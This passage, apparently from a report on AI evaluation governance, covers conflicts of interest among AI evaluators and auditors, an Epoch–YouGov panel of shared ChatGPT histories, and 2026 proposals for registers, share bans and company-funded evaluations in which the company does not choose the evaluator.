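The point about cooperation holds for unreleased models and internal records, but less so for public use. Epoch and the polling company YouGov collected ChatGPT histories from 5,000 Americans who agreed to share them, covering December 2022 to December 2025. This produced a record of real use that no lab selected. The panel includes only people who used ChatGPT in 2026, so it misses those who had stopped by then, and like the AI Observatory it depends on volunteers.

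The safeguards now in use are mostly promises and disclosures. METR discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove, and OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI has given $2 million to a research network on AI and children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the network's researchers control their conclusions, and their findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. This commitment is stronger than the review in OpenAI's own economic programme.

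*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends stricter rules, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to a company under audit, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in that company. Epoch discloses that its diversified portfolio includes semiconductor and AI shares. Its funding page doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether Epoch owns shares in any company whose models it ranks.

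*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring companies to pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. Companies would also have to share the information the evaluator needs, and the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding something. These rules would address companies' selection of their partners and much of the evaluators' fear of losing access. The proposal also warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. For example, a government agency that assigned evaluators might favour those who shared its view of the country's AI industry.
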